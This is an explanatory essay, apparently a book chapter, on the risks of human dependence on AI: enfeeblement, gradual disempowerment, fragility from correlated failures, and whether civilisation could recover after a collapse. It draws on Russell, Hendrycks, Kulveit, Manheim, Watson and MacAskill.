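Stuart Russell's image of passengers on a ship run by machines comes from *Human Compatible* (2019), which argues that civilisation has survived because each generation taught the next. Russell puts the total effort at about a trillion person-years, or roughly ten years for each of the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived. Books could store knowledge but not use it, so somebody always had to learn it. Machines that can use knowledge remove the practical reason for learning it. One person might sensibly choose not to spend years learning a skill that machines already have, but if everybody did this, humanity would lose its independence and find it very hard to recover.

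However, a machine that has the knowledge might also be able to teach it. In the past, a skill could vanish when one generation failed to learn it. With a good AI tutor, a later generation could relearn it even if no human teacher was left. This argument is strong as long as the machines work and can explain what they do, but people would still need a reason to study. People still learn chess and Go for pleasure, but probably few would learn to maintain a sewage plant for the same reason. Russell thinks the solution has to be cultural, with people continuing to value being capable.

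*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, explains why individual choice may not be enough. Companies and governments that hand work to AI will outcompete those that do not. The world then becomes faster and more complicated, so people need even more AI to cope. Eventually they have little reason to learn anything, lose their understanding of how civilisation works and become completely dependent on AI. The paper calls this condition enfeeblement.

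But people often control work they could not do themselves. A minister can order a submarine without knowing how to weld, and can cancel the contract if the boat is late. On this view, people who warn of enfeeblement confuse being unskilled with being powerless. However, ministers can usually manage without expertise because experts advise them, and the Astute project suffered when the ministry had too few experts. If all the advisers were machines of the same kind as those doing the work, one fault might affect both.

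People may lose influence even if they keep their skills and no AI system seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does the work and generates the revenue, that need weakens. Losses of influence in one area can then cause losses in another, for example when companies that no longer need many human workers use their wealth to shape laws.

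Pensioners are a good counterexample because they do little paid work but still have plenty of political influence through their votes and property. AI advisers that faithfully served their users could also help voters notice when they were losing control. These are reasonable answers where elections and courts work well, but governments may respect votes and property partly because they need the public's cooperation. The second answer also assumes that the advisers are trustworthy, which is hard to establish without some independent expertise. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, training more engineers would help people discover that something was wrong but wouldn't give them the power to change it.

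### Fragility

Dependence on machines is most dangerous if the machines can all fail together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that a future invention might devastate any civilisation that made it, unless the world was much better governed than it is now. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim argues that many useful inventions together could have the same effect. He suggests that if technology keeps developing, societies may become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

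The starting point is a simple formula. If a system needs all of its N parts, and part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the chance that the system fails is:

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

If each part has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% with 10 parts and 63% with 100. If each of the 100 parts had a separate backup, also with a 1% chance of failing, the chance that any part and its backup would both fail is about 1%. But a backup with the same fault as the original may fail at the same time, and if every backup did, the risk would still be 63%.

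Manheim contrasts this with nature, where several different species can often fill the same role. Human skill can provide this more useful kind of backup, because people and machines tend to fail for different reasons. A second copy of the same AI system would be much cheaper, but it could have the same flaws as the first.

A failure leads to collapse only under three further conditions. People must be unable to fall back on simpler systems, perhaps because they have scrapped the old equipment and the workers who knew the old techniques have left. Failures must also be rare enough that society builds systems too complicated to maintain or replace in time. Finally, one failure must set off others, or many failures must share a cause. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, for example, car makers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory.

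Manheim says the hypothesis would be wrong if new technology made critical systems more robust, if societies became rich enough to afford plenty of backups, or if engineers learned to foresee nearly all failures. AI could help with each of these. The same kind of machine checking that confirmed the Riemann proof can rule out some faults in software before anybody uses it, and Manheim mentions provably safe software as a possible counterweight. It is easier to defend the more limited claim that society will probably end up with fewer backups than it should have, because companies invest too little in preventing failures whose costs fall mostly on others.

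### Whether civilisation would recover

In the essay *The Technological Wavefront*, the technologist Nell Watson suggests that a society grows more complex as long as it can meet its increasing needs in time. If a large failure prevents this, the society might fall back to a simpler level that it can sustain, losing knowledge in the process. Watson thinks this is more likely than extinction. Much practical knowledge exists only in the minds of some people in a single generation, and survivors might be unable to recover the lost complexity because earlier generations had used up the cheap, accessible fuel.

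Watson recommends storing printed manuals from several decades, so that survivors could find instructions for whatever level of technology they could still support. This is a cheap and sensible precaution, but manuals leave out tacit knowledge and may also leave out a step, as Vitruvius perhaps omitted hot mixing.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues more optimistically in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that civilisation would probably recover even if 99% of people died. About 80 million would remain, more than enough to farm and specialise. They would inherit crops, tools, libraries and the knowledge that modern technology is possible. Past societies have recovered from terrible losses, such as the Black Death. MacAskill shares Watson's concern about fuel, and wants to leave easily mined coal in the ground partly so that survivors could use it.

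In MacAskill's scenario, a disaster kills 99% of people. If the deaths were random, a profession of 100,000 would still have about 1,000 members, the same share of the population as before, and they could train others. A speciality with only 100 members would have one survivor on average, and a 37% chance of having none. By contrast, if machines had replaced every practitioner, there would be no experts even if the whole population survived, however large the profession had once been. Recovery would then depend on records, related skills and whatever machines still worked.

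MacAskill also considers a much longer period than most people who worry about decline do. A recovery that took 300 years would make little difference to the very long future, but several generations would live with less than their ancestors had. Step 5 could therefore be true for them even if civilisation eventually recovered.

Stored AI models might shorten that period. Appiah notes that a language model is a fixed set of numbers that somebody could download to a laptop. An offline copy could answer a survivor's particular questions, which no printed manual can do, and might pass on some know-how that nobody had written down. Survivors would still need electricity and a working computer, and would have to relearn how to make computers before the last ones wore out.
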